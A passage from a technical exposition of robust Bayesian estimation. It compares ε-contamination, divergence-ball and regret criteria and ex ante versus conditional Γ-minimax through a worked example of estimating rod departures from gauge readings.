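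Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, also consider two narrower classes of contamination, those that are symmetric with a single peak and those that leave the whole prior with a single peak. Requiring H to be symmetric with a single peak does not bound the worst case of x/2, because H can still be uniform from −z to z for any z, and the average risk of x/2 under that distribution, (1 + z²/3)/4, grows without limit as z increases. If the range is also limited, so that no stray rod is more than m micrometres off, the worst case of x/2 at ε = 0.1 is 0.45 + 0.025(1 + m²), which is below 1 as long as m is below about 4.6.

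### The same problem as a cap on the maximum risk

In 1952, Hodges and Lehmann proposed a compromise, now called restricted Bayes estimation, which minimizes the Bayes risk under a guessed prior while keeping the maximum risk at most C. The contamination identity connects it to Γ-minimax estimation.

Let δ* be Γ-minimax for the contamination class, and set the cap C equal to its maximum risk. Take any other estimator δ that respects the cap. Then

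(1 − ε)·r(π₀,δ) + εC ≥ (1 − ε)·r(π₀,δ) + ε·sup R(θ,δ) ≥ (1 − ε)·r(π₀,δ*) + εC.

The first step holds because δ respects the cap, and the second because δ* minimises the weighted sum. Cancelling εC leaves r(π₀,δ) ≥ r(π₀,δ*), so δ* solves the capped problem. Up to a scale factor and a constant, the contamination criterion is the Lagrangian of the capped problem, with multiplier ε/(1 − ε) on the maximum risk.

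The converse is harder to prove. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, credit Hodges and Lehmann with the result that, for a normal mean, where the minimax risk is 1, each cap of 1 + t corresponds to some ε. This helps when ε is hard to state. An inspector may not know what share of the rods is foreign but may be quite sure that no rod should have an expected squared error more than twice that of the plain reading. That is a cap of 2, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.05 in this example.

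The equivalence also gives a second reason to use the contamination class. Someone who does not believe there are stray rods and only wants protection against a bad prior gets the same estimator.

### Limiting how far the estimate moves

Most of the harm from x/2 comes from large readings. It turns a reading of 20 into 10, although a gauge with variance 1 is almost never 10 micrometres out. Efron and Morris (1971), in *Limiting the Risk of Bayes and Empirical Bayes Estimators*, looked for rules that avoid this high risk far from the prior mean and still perform well when the prior is right. Their limited-translation rule follows the Bayes estimator until it has moved the reading by some limit k, and never moves it further. For the gauge,

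δ(x) = x/2 if |x| ≤ 2k, and x − k or x + k for larger positive or negative readings.

With k = 1, the estimator turns a reading of 1.5 into 0.75, as the Bayes estimator does, but it turns 3 into 2 and 20 into 19.

The maximum risk of this rule is 1 + k². To see why, write the rule as x + g(x), where g is the correction, and let U = x − θ be the gauge error. The risk is the average of (U + g)², which equals 1 plus the average of g² + 2Ug. For normal errors, a result called Stein's identity replaces the average of U·g(x) by the average of the slope g′(x), so

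R(θ,δ) = 1 + average of [g(x)² + 2g′(x)].

The correction never exceeds k in size and its slope is never positive, so the risk is at most 1 + k². For a rod far from nominal, nearly every reading gets a correction of size exactly k. The error is then U − k or U + k, with mean square 1 + k², so the risk approaches the bound as the rod gets farther from nominal.

The Bayes risk under π₀ exceeds 0.5 by the average squared difference between the rule's guess and x/2. With k = 1 the two guesses differ only for readings beyond 2, which make up 16% of readings under π₀, and the average squared difference is 0.028. The rule therefore has a Bayes risk of 0.53 and a maximum risk of 2. At ε = 0.1 its worst case is

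0.9 × 0.528 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68,

compared with 1 for the plain reading and infinity for x/2.

| True departure θ | Risk of x | Risk of x/2 | Risk of limited translation, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.25 | 2.00 |

The limit k = 1 is not the best for ε = 0.1. Solving Koenker and Gu's equation for the best limit at each ε gives the following values for this example.

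| Share of rods that can be anything, ε | Best limit k | Bayes risk if π₀ is right | Maximum risk | Worst case over Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 2.89 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Allowing for one stray rod in a hundred (the top row) raises the Bayes risk under π₀ by less than 0.01 and lowers the maximum risk from infinity to about 2.9. The Bayes risk under π₀ keeps rising with ε, and at ε = 0.4 the inspector has lost more than a third of the benefit of the records. The exact choice of k matters little, since using k = 1 instead of 0.81 at ε = 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to the risk in the worst case.

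Efron and Morris proposed similar rules for when the inspector estimates the prior's mean and variance from many rods. Ghosh et al. (2009) extended limited translation to several measurements per unit. They found that it does much better than the usual Bayesian estimator for units far from the mean, and not much worse for units near it.

### The exact estimator

Limited translation approximates the Γ-minimax estimator but cannot equal it, because a Bayes estimator for normal data is a smooth function of the reading, while the limited-translation rule has corners at ±2k. Koenker and Gu explain where the approximation comes from.

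Zhang's formula for the Bayes estimator, x + f′(x)/f(x) with f the density of the readings, has a counterpart for the Bayes risk:

minimum Bayes risk = 1 − average of [f′(x)/f(x)]².

For π₀ the ratio is −x/2 and the readings have variance 2, so the formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, as it should. The average on the right is the Fisher information of f, so the worst contamination for the inspector is the one that minimizes it.

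In 1964 Peter Huber solved the version of this problem in which the opponent contaminates the readings directly instead of the rods. The worst density is proportional to the original in the middle and falls off exponentially in the tails, where f′/f is constant. Putting this density into x + f′/f gives the limited-translation rule, whose correction stops growing at a fixed size. The real opponent can choose only the rods, and gauge error then blurs the distribution it chooses, so it cannot produce Huber's abrupt change from normal to exponential. The limited-translation rule is therefore the best response to an opponent slightly stronger than the real one.

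Colin Mallows posed the exact problem in 1978 for the case where π₀ puts all its probability on zero. He conjectured that the worst contamination lies on evenly spaced points, with probabilities that decline exponentially. Peter Bickel took up the same case in 1983 as the problem of estimating a normal mean while doing well at one point. He and J. R. Collins discussed in detail why the worst contamination is discrete. Koenker and Gu's calculations support the exponential decline, at least approximately, but not the even spacing. In their example, with a probability of 0.2 at zero, the gaps between neighbouring points in one tail range from 1.29 to 1.96.

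The points lie where the estimator's risk reaches its maximum, for the same reason as in the bounded problem. The exact estimator is the posterior mean under π₀ mixed with point masses at these points. For a normal π₀, it is a smoothed version of the limited translation estimator near zero. In the tails it oscillates slightly around the limited translation estimator, because the estimate is pulled a little towards each point in turn.

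James Berger's 1985 textbook described the exact estimator as "usually extremely messy and difficult to work with", but Koenker and Gu disagree. Alfio Marazzi had already found accurate solutions for a normal π₀ in 1985 by assuming the exponential decline, and modern optimisation software can find them without that assumption. In Koenker and Gu's calculations for a normal π₀ and ε = 0.1, the exact estimator has a Bayes risk of 0.55 under π₀ and a maximum risk of 1.64. Its worst-case Bayes risk is therefore about 0.66, and that of limited translation is at most about 0.01 higher.

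The approximation is worse for other priors. If π₀ puts half the rods at +2 and half at −2, the rule from Huber's problem has a worst-case Bayes risk of about 0.57 at ε = 0.1, compared with about 0.52 for the exact estimator. If π₀ puts half at +1 and half at −1, and no rod can lie outside that range, the Bayes estimator tanh(x) is already minimax, with a maximum risk of 0.45, so it is Γ-minimax for every ε. The approximation, which limits the correction, has a higher risk than tanh(x) for every rod in the range, with a maximum above 0.62.

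Koenker and Gu also estimate π₀ from the readings before contaminating it, choosing the prior under which the observed readings are most probable. In simulations with 100 rods and a true prior that is normal with variance 1, this estimated prior gave an average squared error of 0.57. Contaminating it with ε = 0.05 left the average squared error at 0.57, probably because the error in the estimated prior was larger than the change. Contamination also held the maximum risk to about 2.1, whereas without it the maximum risk is infinite.

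The identity holds for any kind of data, though infinite risks are not always the problem. *Γ-Minimax and Restricted-Risk Bayes Estimation of Multiple Poisson Means Under ε-Contaminations* (DasGupta and Bose, 1988) treats the contamination problem and the capped problem together for several Poisson means, such as the average numbers of scratches on rods from several batches.

### Measuring distance from the chosen prior

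The contamination class leaves out some priors that most people would call close to π₀. A normal prior with variance 2 has a density at zero that is 71% of π₀'s, so it cannot be a mixture that gives π₀ weight 0.9, and it belongs to the class only when ε is at least 0.29. An inspector who suspects that all the rods vary somewhat more than the records show needs a set that contains every prior within some distance of π₀.

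Economists most often measure the distance between π and π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(θ)/π₀(θ)] under π. It is zero if the two priors are identical, and infinite if π gives positive probability to any set that has probability zero under π₀. Γ contains every prior whose divergence from π₀ is at most a radius λ.

For a given estimator, the worst prior in this set has a simple form. It reweights π₀ towards the values of θ where the risk is high:

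π*(θ) is proportional to π₀(θ)·exp(R(θ,δ)/κ),

where the constant κ is set so that the divergence of π* is exactly λ. The proof is one line of algebra. For any prior π, with D for the divergence,

average of R under π − κ·D(π, π₀) = constant − κ·D(π, π*).

A divergence is never negative, and every prior in Γ has D(π, π₀) ≤ λ, with equality at π*. The right side is therefore largest when π = π*, so no other prior in Γ gives a higher average risk.

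The risk of cx is c² + (1 − c)²θ². Reweighting the normal π₀ by the exponential of a multiple of θ² gives another normal distribution with mean 0 and a larger variance s. The constraint fixes s through

½(s − 1 − log s) = λ,

and s is the largest average of θ² that any prior in the set can have. As with a bound on the variance, the Γ-minimax estimator is therefore sx/(1 + s), with a guaranteed risk of s/(1 + s).

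The radius is hard to choose directly because most people have no sense of how large a divergence of 0.125 is. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, suggest choosing it so that the range of prior means in the set matches what the researcher already believes about the parameter. For the gauge, the prior in the set with the largest mean is a shifted copy of π₀, and a shift of b gives a divergence of b²/2. An inspector who thinks the average departure could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 would therefore set λ = 0.125, which gives s = 1.88 and the estimator 0.65x.

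Giacomini and colleagues apply this approach to parameters that data can only narrow to a range, such as how strongly labour supply responds to wages. Earlier studies suggest a benchmark prior within the range, but not its exact shape. Giacomini and colleagues take the worst case over posteriors and vary only the part of the prior that the data can never revise. If the rest of the prior could vary too, a prior that fits the data very badly could determine the estimate. As the radius grows, the set eventually includes every prior on the range, provided the benchmark covers all of it.

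The Wasserstein distance between π₀ and π is the smallest root-mean-square change in the rods' departures that would turn π₀ into π. Rounding every departure to the nearest tenth of a micrometre gives a prior that is close to π₀ in this distance, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀ is infinite because the rounded prior is discrete.

Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that if π₀ is normal, the worst prior within a given Wasserstein distance is also normal and the best estimator is linear, even with several parameters. With one parameter, a short argument is enough. The root mean square of θ is the prior's Wasserstein distance from a prior that puts everything at zero. It is 1 for π₀, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 1 + ρ for any prior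 within ρ of π₀. The normal prior with standard deviation 1 + ρ reaches this limit and lies exactly ρ from π₀. The estimator is again sx/(1 + s), now with s = (1 + ρ)².

A radius of 0 gives x/2, and as the radius grows the estimator approaches x. Nguyen and colleagues treat the radius as a measure of how much the statistician trusts π₀, or as a setting to tune for the best predictions. Matching the range of prior means also works here and is simpler because the largest mean in the set is ρ.

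| Range of prior means allowed | Kullback–Leibler radius λ | Estimator and guaranteed risk | Wasserstein radius ρ | Estimator and guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.65x, 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.69x, 0.69 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.76x, 0.76 | 1 | 0.80x, 0.80 |

For a normal π₀ and a single rod, both distances give the same problem as bounding the variance, and the radius determines the bound.

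This also means that neither set handles stray rods well. Under the earlier prior, where one rod in ten comes from a machine that cuts 10 micrometres too long, the average θ² is 11. Any ball that contains this prior therefore has s of at least 11, and the estimator multiplies x by at least 0.92. The inspector loses nearly all the benefit of the records to allow for a tenth of the rods. The limited-translation rule with k = 1 has a Bayes risk of 0.68 under the same prior. If every rod instead follows a normal prior with variance 2, that rule has a Bayes risk of 0.71, slightly above its guarantee of 0.68 for ε = 0.1 but below the 0.75 of x/2. On these numbers, limited translation looks like the safer default for a single normal mean, because it does tolerably well when the variance is somewhat wrong, while the linear rules do badly with outliers unless they stay close to x.

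Nguyen and colleagues also allow the gauge error to vary within a Wasserstein ball, which moves the estimate in the opposite direction. If the radius is 0.5 for both the departures and the gauge error, each has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the worst case. The reading and the records are then equally unreliable, so the best estimator is again x/2, but its guaranteed risk rises from 0.5 to 1.125.

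They also describe an older result for a Kullback–Leibler ball around the joint distribution of parameter and reading, where the opponent may distort the prior, the gauge and the link between them. If the joint distribution at the centre is normal, its Bayes estimator remains optimal whatever the radius. The inspector therefore estimates x/2 for every radius, and a larger radius only raises the guaranteed risk. This is the same estimate the inspector would use with no doubts about the model, so a ball of this kind does not help an inspector who trusts the gauge and doubts only the records.

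## Taking the worst case before or after seeing the data

An inspector with a single prior can choose an estimator before taking the reading, or wait for the reading and then look for the best guess. Both routes lead to the same guess, because the Bayes risk is an average over readings:

r(π,δ) = average over x of [ average of (θ − δ(x))² over the posterior given x ],

where the prior determines how much weight each reading gets. The bracket for one reading contains only the guess for that reading, so the inspector can minimise the brackets one at a time. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, point out that Bayesians rely on this routinely. They usually compute the best action after the data and claim optimality before the data.

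With a set of priors, we can't find the best guess for each reading separately. The worst-case Bayes risk is a maximum over priors of an average over readings, and the same prior applies to every reading. Changing the guess for one reading can change which prior is worst, and therefore the best guesses for all the other readings.

### Two guesses for one reading

An inspector who waits can still guard against the worst prior. They update every prior in Γ by Bayes' theorem and then choose the guess a that minimises

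max over π in Γ of [ average of (θ − a)² over the posterior of π given x ].

This is conditional Γ-minimax. Giacomini and colleagues cite DasGupta and Studden (1989) and Betrò and Ruggeri (1992) among the early papers on it. The criterion in the earlier sections, which takes the worst case once for each whole estimator, is ex ante Γ-minimax. Γ-minimax without a qualifier nearly always means the ex ante criterion.

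For the two machines, which cut rods 1 micrometre too long or too short on average, the posterior means after a reading x are (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2, each with variance 1/2. The worst case for any guess is the machine whose posterior mean is farther from it, so the guess with the smallest worst-case loss is the midpoint, x/2. That loss is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 at every reading.

The ex ante estimator for the same two priors was x/2 + ½·tanh(x/2). At x = 2 it gives a guess of 1.38, while the conditional estimator, x/2, gives 1.00. Over all readings, the ex ante estimator has the lower worst-case Bayes risk, 0.66 compared with 0.75. But once the reading is 2, the conditional guess has the lower worst-case expected loss, 0.75 compared with 1.28.

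Someone who planned to guess 1.38 and then reconsidered with the same set of priors and the same caution would therefore change the guess to 1.00. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

A reading of 2 is about 7.4 times as probable from the long-cutting machine as from the short-cutting one, but the conditional guess does not use this fact. It updates each prior separately, and the resulting posteriors do not reflect how well each prior predicted the reading. The ex ante estimator does use it, because the equal mixture behind that estimator gives the long-cutting machine a probability of 88% after a reading of 2. Adding all the mixtures to Γ does not help the conditional guess, because after any reading some mixture still puts nearly all its weight on the short-cutting machine.

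One could instead drop the priors under which the reading was improbable. Giacomini and colleagues report no consensus on how to update a set of priors, and they place I. J. Good's type II maximum likelihood rule at the opposite extreme from updating them all. That rule keeps only the prior under which the data were most probable. For the two machines it gives (x + 1)/2 after a positive reading and (x − 1)/2 after a negative one, so 1.50 at x = 2. Its worst-case Bayes risk is 0.74, only slightly better than that of x/2, because it settles on one machine even when a reading near zero gives little evidence for either.

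When Γ is large, conditional Γ-minimax can prevent the inspector from learning from the data. Suppose the production gate rejects rods more than m micrometres from nominal, and Γ contains every prior on [−m, m]. No reading changes a prior that puts all its probability on one value of θ, so the set of posteriors still contains every point of the interval. The conditional guess is therefore 0 whatever the gauge shows, and its largest risk is m². For m = 1 this is 1, compared with a largest risk of 0.45 for the ex ante estimator tanh(x). For m = 3 it is 9, nine times the risk of reporting the reading itself. Lim and Park note the same problem for the set of all priors whenever every parameter value could have produced the data.

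### An opponent who can choose again

In the game against the statistician, the opponent must commit to one prior before the reading under the ex ante criterion, but can pick a new prior for each reading under the conditional criterion.

| Estimator | Guess at x = 2 | Worst case if the opponent keeps one machine | Worst case if it chooses again for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
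| 2x/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| x/2 + ½·tanh(x/2) | 1.38 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| (x + 1)/2 if x > 0, (x − 1)/2 if x < 0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 1.50 |

Using the reading to infer which machine cut the rod helps against an opponent who must choose the machine before the reading is taken, but hurts against one who can switch afterward. The estimator x/2 does not use the reading this way, so the opponent gains nothing by switching.

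The two criteria agree if the opponent already has this freedom before the reading. Each prior in Γ implies a joint distribution of parameter and reading. The set of these joint distributions is rectangular if it contains every combination of a distribution of the reading from the set with posteriors from the set, chosen separately for each reading. Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed that people who judge by the worst prior in a set are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and they update it prior by prior.

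The set for the two machines is not rectangular, because it lacks the combinations in which the machine depends on the reading. If we add them all, x/2 is the ex ante solution for the enlarged set. But some of the added distributions contradict what the inspector knows about the gauge. For example, if high readings came with the short-cutting machine's posterior and low readings with the long-cutting machine's, the gauge error would no longer be normal with variance 1.

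Lim, citing Ellis, notes that a set built from several priors and one known error distribution is never rectangular in this sense if every reading is possible under every parameter value, as with normal gauge error. The two criteria can still give the same answer in a particular problem, but this is not guaranteed.

### Free data that seem harmful

With a single prior, free information never raises the expected loss, because the statistician can ignore it. The same holds for ex ante Γ-minimax, since the available estimators include those that ignore the extra information. Under conditional Γ-minimax, free information can raise the expected loss.

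Suppose one rod in ten is 1 micrometre too long and the rest are exactly nominal. The day shift cuts half the rods and the night shift the other half, but nobody recorded how the long rods divide between the shifts. The inspector has no gauge and must guess θ, which is 1 or 0. If a share q of the rods is long, a guess a has expected loss

q(1 − a)² + (1 − q)a² = a² + q(1 − 2a).

With q = 0.1, the best guess is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.09, the same under every prior that fits the records.

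Now suppose the inspector can see the label with the rod's shift for free. If the label reads "day", the share of long rods on that shift could be anything from 0 to 0.2. For any guess below one half, the worst case is a share of 0.2, so the best guess is 0.2 and the worst-case loss is 0.16. The same is true if the label reads "night". The inspector knows in advance that either label will raise the worst-case loss from 0.09 to 0.16, and so would pay to avoid seeing the label.

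Looking at the label also increases the inspector's Bayes risk. The conditional rule is to guess 0.2 for every rod. Under every prior in Γ, this rule has a Bayes risk of 0.10, compared with 0.09 for always guessing 0.1. The ex ante solution is to guess 0.1 and ignore the label.

The mistake comes from combining two worst cases that cannot both hold. If 20% of the day shift's rods are long, none of the night shift's are, because the overall share in the records is 10%. Taking the worst case separately for each label treats both shares as 20%.

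### When the conditional criterion keeps the original priors

Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (November 2026 version) shows when this can happen. In its opening example, a regulator decides whether to approve a policy for one population based on a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 or +2 with equal probability. The effect θ in the target population is within 1 of that, so it lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The study reports a negative or a positive effect and is right with probability p ≥ 1/2. Approving the policy has loss −θ and rejecting it has loss 0.

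The regulator also believes that the target effect is zero on average. If the negative effects average −t, for some t between 1 and 3, then the positive ones must average +t. Always approving the policy has an expected loss of 0 for every such t, so its ex ante worst case is 0.

Taking the worst case after the study gives a different figure. After a negative report, the expected loss of approving is (2p − 1)t, which is largest at t = 3, where it equals 3(2p − 1). After a positive report it is −(2p − 1)t, which is largest at t = 1, where it equals −(2p − 1). Each report has probability one half, so the average is

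½·3(2p − 1) − ½(2p − 1) = 2p − 1.

For a study that is right nine times in ten, this is 0.8. The more accurate the study is, the worse always approving looks, even though that policy ignores the study. A regulator who could only always approve or always reject, and who broke ties in favour of approval, would approve under the ex ante criterion and reject under the conditional one. Under both criteria, a regulator who could follow the study would approve only after a positive report. The distortion in this example therefore affects how the regulator values an action more than which action they take. In the shift-label example, it also affects the guess.

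Lim's diagnosis uses the enlarged set of joint distributions in which the opponent may pick a new prior for each possible report. Conditional Γ-minimax is the same as ex ante Γ-minimax over this larger set. If the opponent picks t = 3 after one report and t = 1 after the other, the implied prior has an average effect of −(2p − 1), but the regulator allowed only priors with an average effect of zero.

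To find out when this cannot happen, Lim generalises a basic property of Bayesian updating: the average of the posteriors, taken over the data one expects to see, equals the prior. With a set of priors, one picks any posterior from the updated set for each possible data set, then averages the chosen posteriors in the same way. Lim's requirement, called Aumann plausibility, is that the set of all such averages is exactly the original Γ.

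The theorem covers sets in which every prior gives the data the same distribution. For these sets, the requirement holds if and only if Γ has the structure Lim calls partially identified ambiguity. Unlimited data would reveal some features of the problem, such as the effect in the study population. Every prior in Γ must give these features the same distribution. For each possible value of the features, Γ may contain many distributions over the θ that fit that value, as long as the choice for one value does not restrict the choice for another. The regulator's belief in a zero average breaks this condition, because choosing −3 on the negative side forces +3 on the positive side. The inspector's knowledge of the overall share of long rods breaks it in the same way.

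The label would do no harm if the inspector did not know that overall share. If the inspector knew only that each shift's share of long rods was at most 0.2, the worst-case loss would be 0.16 both before and after seeing the label. Lim proves more generally that, under partially identified ambiguity, a more informative experiment is never worth less to someone who uses the conditional criterion, just as in the classical theory for a single prior.

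Lim concludes that statisticians should use conditional Γ-minimax only when Γ has this structure. Even then, the opponent has more freedom than under the ex ante criterion, because the distribution of θ among the values that fit the revealed features may change with the data. Lim accepts this extra caution because no data could contradict it, but rejects caution that brings back priors the statistician has excluded.

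The restriction is severe for the problems in the earlier sections. A long series of gauge readings would narrow θ to a single value, so a Γ with the required structure can contain only one prior. For the normal mean, the binomial proportion and the Poisson count, Lim's argument therefore implies that, of the two criteria, only the ex ante one is worth using with a set of priors.

### One prior for what the data can reveal

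The best-known Γ with this structure comes from Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa (2021). It has a single prior for the quantities that data can reveal and allows every possible distribution for the rest. They split the prior because data can correct a bad choice for the revealed quantities but not for the rest, where a single prior would influence the answer equally however many observations there were.

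As an example of the class, suppose the gauge is badly calibrated and has a constant but unknown offset of at most half a micrometre for each rod. Repeated readings would reveal φ, the sum of the departure θ and the offset, but θ could still be anywhere from φ − 0.5 to φ + 0.5. Let φ have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the gauge error again have variance 1. After a reading x, the posterior of φ is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, and the posterior mean of θ can be anything from x/2 − 0.5 to x/2 + 0.5.

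Given a guess a and a value of φ, the worst θ is the end of its range farther from a. The worst-case expected loss is therefore the average of (|φ − a| + 0.5)² over the posterior of φ. This is smallest at a = x/2, where it equals 1.31. With many readings on the same rod, the loss would fall towards 0.25 but no lower, because the offset stays unknown.

Every prior in this class gives the readings the same distribution, so none predicts them better than another. Giacomini and colleagues point out that every updating rule therefore leads to the same set of posteriors, which removes the dispute over which rule to use.

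The ex ante and conditional answers still differ. If the opponent must choose the distribution of the offset for each φ before the reading, x/2 has a worst-case Bayes risk of 1.15, while 0.70x has one of 1.07. Halving the reading makes the estimate too close to zero on average, and the opponent increases this error by placing θ farther from zero. Shrinking less reduces this error. The estimator 0.70x is only the best multiple of the reading, so the true ex ante solution may have a lower worst-case risk.

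Economists mostly use the class with structural vector autoregressions (SVARs), models of how several economic series move together and respond to shocks such as a change in interest rates. The data determine the correlations between the series, but usually only a range of possible responses to each shock. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) follows Giacomini and Kitagawa in reporting the whole range of posterior means and a robust credible region. In large samples, this region covers the true range of responses with the stated probability.

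How much this matters depends on the problem. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some applications, much of the apparent information in an ordinary Bayesian posterior came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. In its own study of the oil market, the robust intervals for the effects of a supply shock were close to the ordinary ones because the data and the assumed signs of the responses confined those effects to a narrow range.

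*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) uses the class and conditional Γ-minimax to choose a future path for a central bank's interest rate. The bank's loss penalizes squared deviations of inflation and output from their targets. The model has a prior on the quantities that past data reveal, and Γ contains every distribution over the responses that fit those quantities.

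The structure of Γ makes this manageable. The worst posterior expected loss over the whole class can be found by taking the worst loss within the range that the revealed quantities allow, then averaging it over their posterior. The average of (|φ − a| + 0.5)² for the faulty gauge is a small example. A computer can draw the revealed quantities from their posterior many times, find the worst loss for each draw, and search for the path with the smallest average worst loss.

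Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that their conditional rule is generally not Bayes for any prior in the class. The ex ante rule would be Bayes for a least favourable prior, and hence admissible under regularity conditions (no other rule would do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere), but it is typically harder to compute. Their main empirical comparison, on US interest rates in 2006 and 2007, is between a Bayes rule with a single prior and the usual practice of treating estimates as the truth, so it offers little evidence about how well the robust rule performs.

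Aradillas Fernández and colleagues solve a small policy problem of this kind under both criteria. They measure loss by regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice, and let the policymaker treat a fraction of the population. Suppose the effect in the study population is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the effect in the target population is within 1 of it, and the study's estimate has a standard error of 1. The ex ante rule is to treat everyone after a positive estimate and nobody after a negative one, while the conditional rule is to treat 75% and 25%, respectively.

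If the policymaker must treat everyone or nobody, the two criteria agree here. Quadrupling the sample, which halves the standard error, makes them disagree. The conditional cut-off stays at zero, but the best ex ante cut-offs become estimates of about 0.16 or −0.16. More generally, whenever the study cannot determine the sign of the target effect, a large enough sample makes the criteria disagree even without fractional treatment. Better data do not remove the disagreement because the remaining uncertainty is about something the data cannot show.

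The conditional rule has another weakness in this problem. It treats 75% after any positive estimate, however large, so its worst-case regret does not shrink to zero as the true effect in the study population grows. This is partly because the two-point prior rules out large effects. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend neither criterion.

### Sticking to the plan

An ex ante guarantee holds only if the statistician carries out the plan. Lim and Park (July 2026) give the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial met every condition. If the published rule was optimal before the trial, the regulator needs a reason to depart from it afterwards. If it does so regularly, the rule's optimality means little.

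Lim and Park propose a test of whether a plan is worth keeping after the data are seen. They prove that the action planned by a minimax rule is still optimal under the posterior from the least favourable prior. The statistician can therefore judge whether a reasonable person could act on that posterior.

Some well-known rules that take the worst case before seeing the data can make poor choices. In an example that Lim and Park take from Jörg Stoye, 1,000 patients received the standard treatment and 550 recovered, while 100 received a new one and 99 recovered. The rule that minimises the largest regret before seeing the data, with no restriction on the priors, subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number who recovered and selects the treatment with the larger result. This gives 50 for the standard treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the standard treatment,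 even though its recovery rate was 55% and the new treatment's was 99%.

Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior in this problem puts all its probability on recovery rates that differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error below 2 points. Only someone certain that the difference is tiny could defend the planned choice after seeing these data.

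They find the same in a problem with two studies, where the minimax-regret rule uses only the study whose population is closer to the target. If that study's estimate is −0.05 and the other's is 5, both with standard error 1, the rule rejects the policy. Yet even if the second population's effect can differ from the target's by up to 2, the ordinary lower confidence limit for the target effect is above 1.

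Neither example restricts the prior, which makes an absurd least favourable prior more likely. Lim and Park observe that an ex ante Γ-minimax rule has the same kind of justification after the data are seen, although the statistician who wrote down Γ already has a set of posteriors to consult. The plan for the two machines passes the test easily. To keep to the guess of 1.38 after a reading of 2, the inspector has to act as if there were an 88% chance that the long-cutting machine made the rod. Anyone who thought the machines equally likely beforehand would reach the same figure.

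Lim and Park also construct criteria under which the statistician never changes their mind after seeing the data. The statistician specifies a distribution for the data and, for each possible data set, the set of beliefs they will hold after seeing it. The statistician then minimises the worst-case loss over those beliefs, averaged over the data. The set may contain the posteriors from Γ, which gives Lim's version of the conditional criterion, or all distributions on a confidence interval. For the gauge, the usual interval x ± 1.96 gives its midpoint x as the guess, and the inspector's records are not used.

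These criteria require a distribution for the data but no prior on θ. Lim and Park argue that the distribution can be easier to supply than the prior. For example, a development economist may have no prior over everything that determines the effect of a cash-transfer programme, but a fair idea of the results that studies of such programmes tend to produce.

However, this kind of consistency does not guarantee a good action. The inspector who plans to guess 0.2 after either shift label, and then does so, is consistent but has a higher Bayes risk than necessary under every prior in Γ.

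The conditional criterion is more practical because it requires an estimate only for the observed data, while the ex ante criterion requires one for every possible data set. Giacomini and colleagues adopt the conditional criterion largely because it is tractable. This advantage is smaller in some problems than in others. When the prior's mean and variance are known, the ex ante estimator is a linear function of the data and can be computed by hand. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use a general algorithm to find an ex ante rule for a policy problem. The rule's worst-case value is 1.45838, compared with the exact optimum of 1.45833.

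For the inspector's gauge, the ex ante criterion seems clearly better. The workshop measures many rods, so it will incur the average loss over readings, and the machine does not change in response to the reading. The conditional criterion has a stronger case when a central bank sets one path for interest rates, cannot commit to a rule in advance, and is unsure about something that no amount of past data would reveal.

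## Minimising regret instead of loss

The ex ante and conditional criteria both rank estimators by their largest expected loss, so the priors under which estimation is hardest tend to determine the answer. Suppose the inspector believes that departures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and some variance t between 0 and 3, and that the gauge error has variance 1. The Γ-minimax estimator is 0.75x, the Bayes estimator for t = 3, and its Bayes risk is at most 0.75 for every t in this range.

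The estimator 0.75x does badly if the rods hardly vary. At t = 0 every rod is exactly nominal, so always guessing 0 would give no error, but 0.75x has a Bayes risk of 0.56. All of that risk is avoidable, but it doesn't affect the gamma-minimax criterion, which depends only on the largest Bayes risk. For 0.75x that is 0.75, at t = 3, where no estimator can do better.

The same problem arises in machine learning when one model has to serve several groups. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that if one group is much harder to predict than the rest, minimising the worst group's risk can mean fitting that group and ignoring the others.

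Suppose the workshop needs a single forecast c for rods from a steady machine, whose departures have mean 0 and variance 1, and an erratic one, with mean 1 and variance 4. The expected squared errors are 1 + c² and 4 + (1 − c)². The erratic machine's error is larger for any sensible forecast, so the worst case is smallest at c = 1, the erratic machine's mean. If the inspector first subtracts the unavoidable errors of 1 and 4, the worst case is smallest at c = ½. Mo and colleagues do the same subtraction for each group and apply the method to kidney transplant data from hundreds of centres.

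### Two benchmarks

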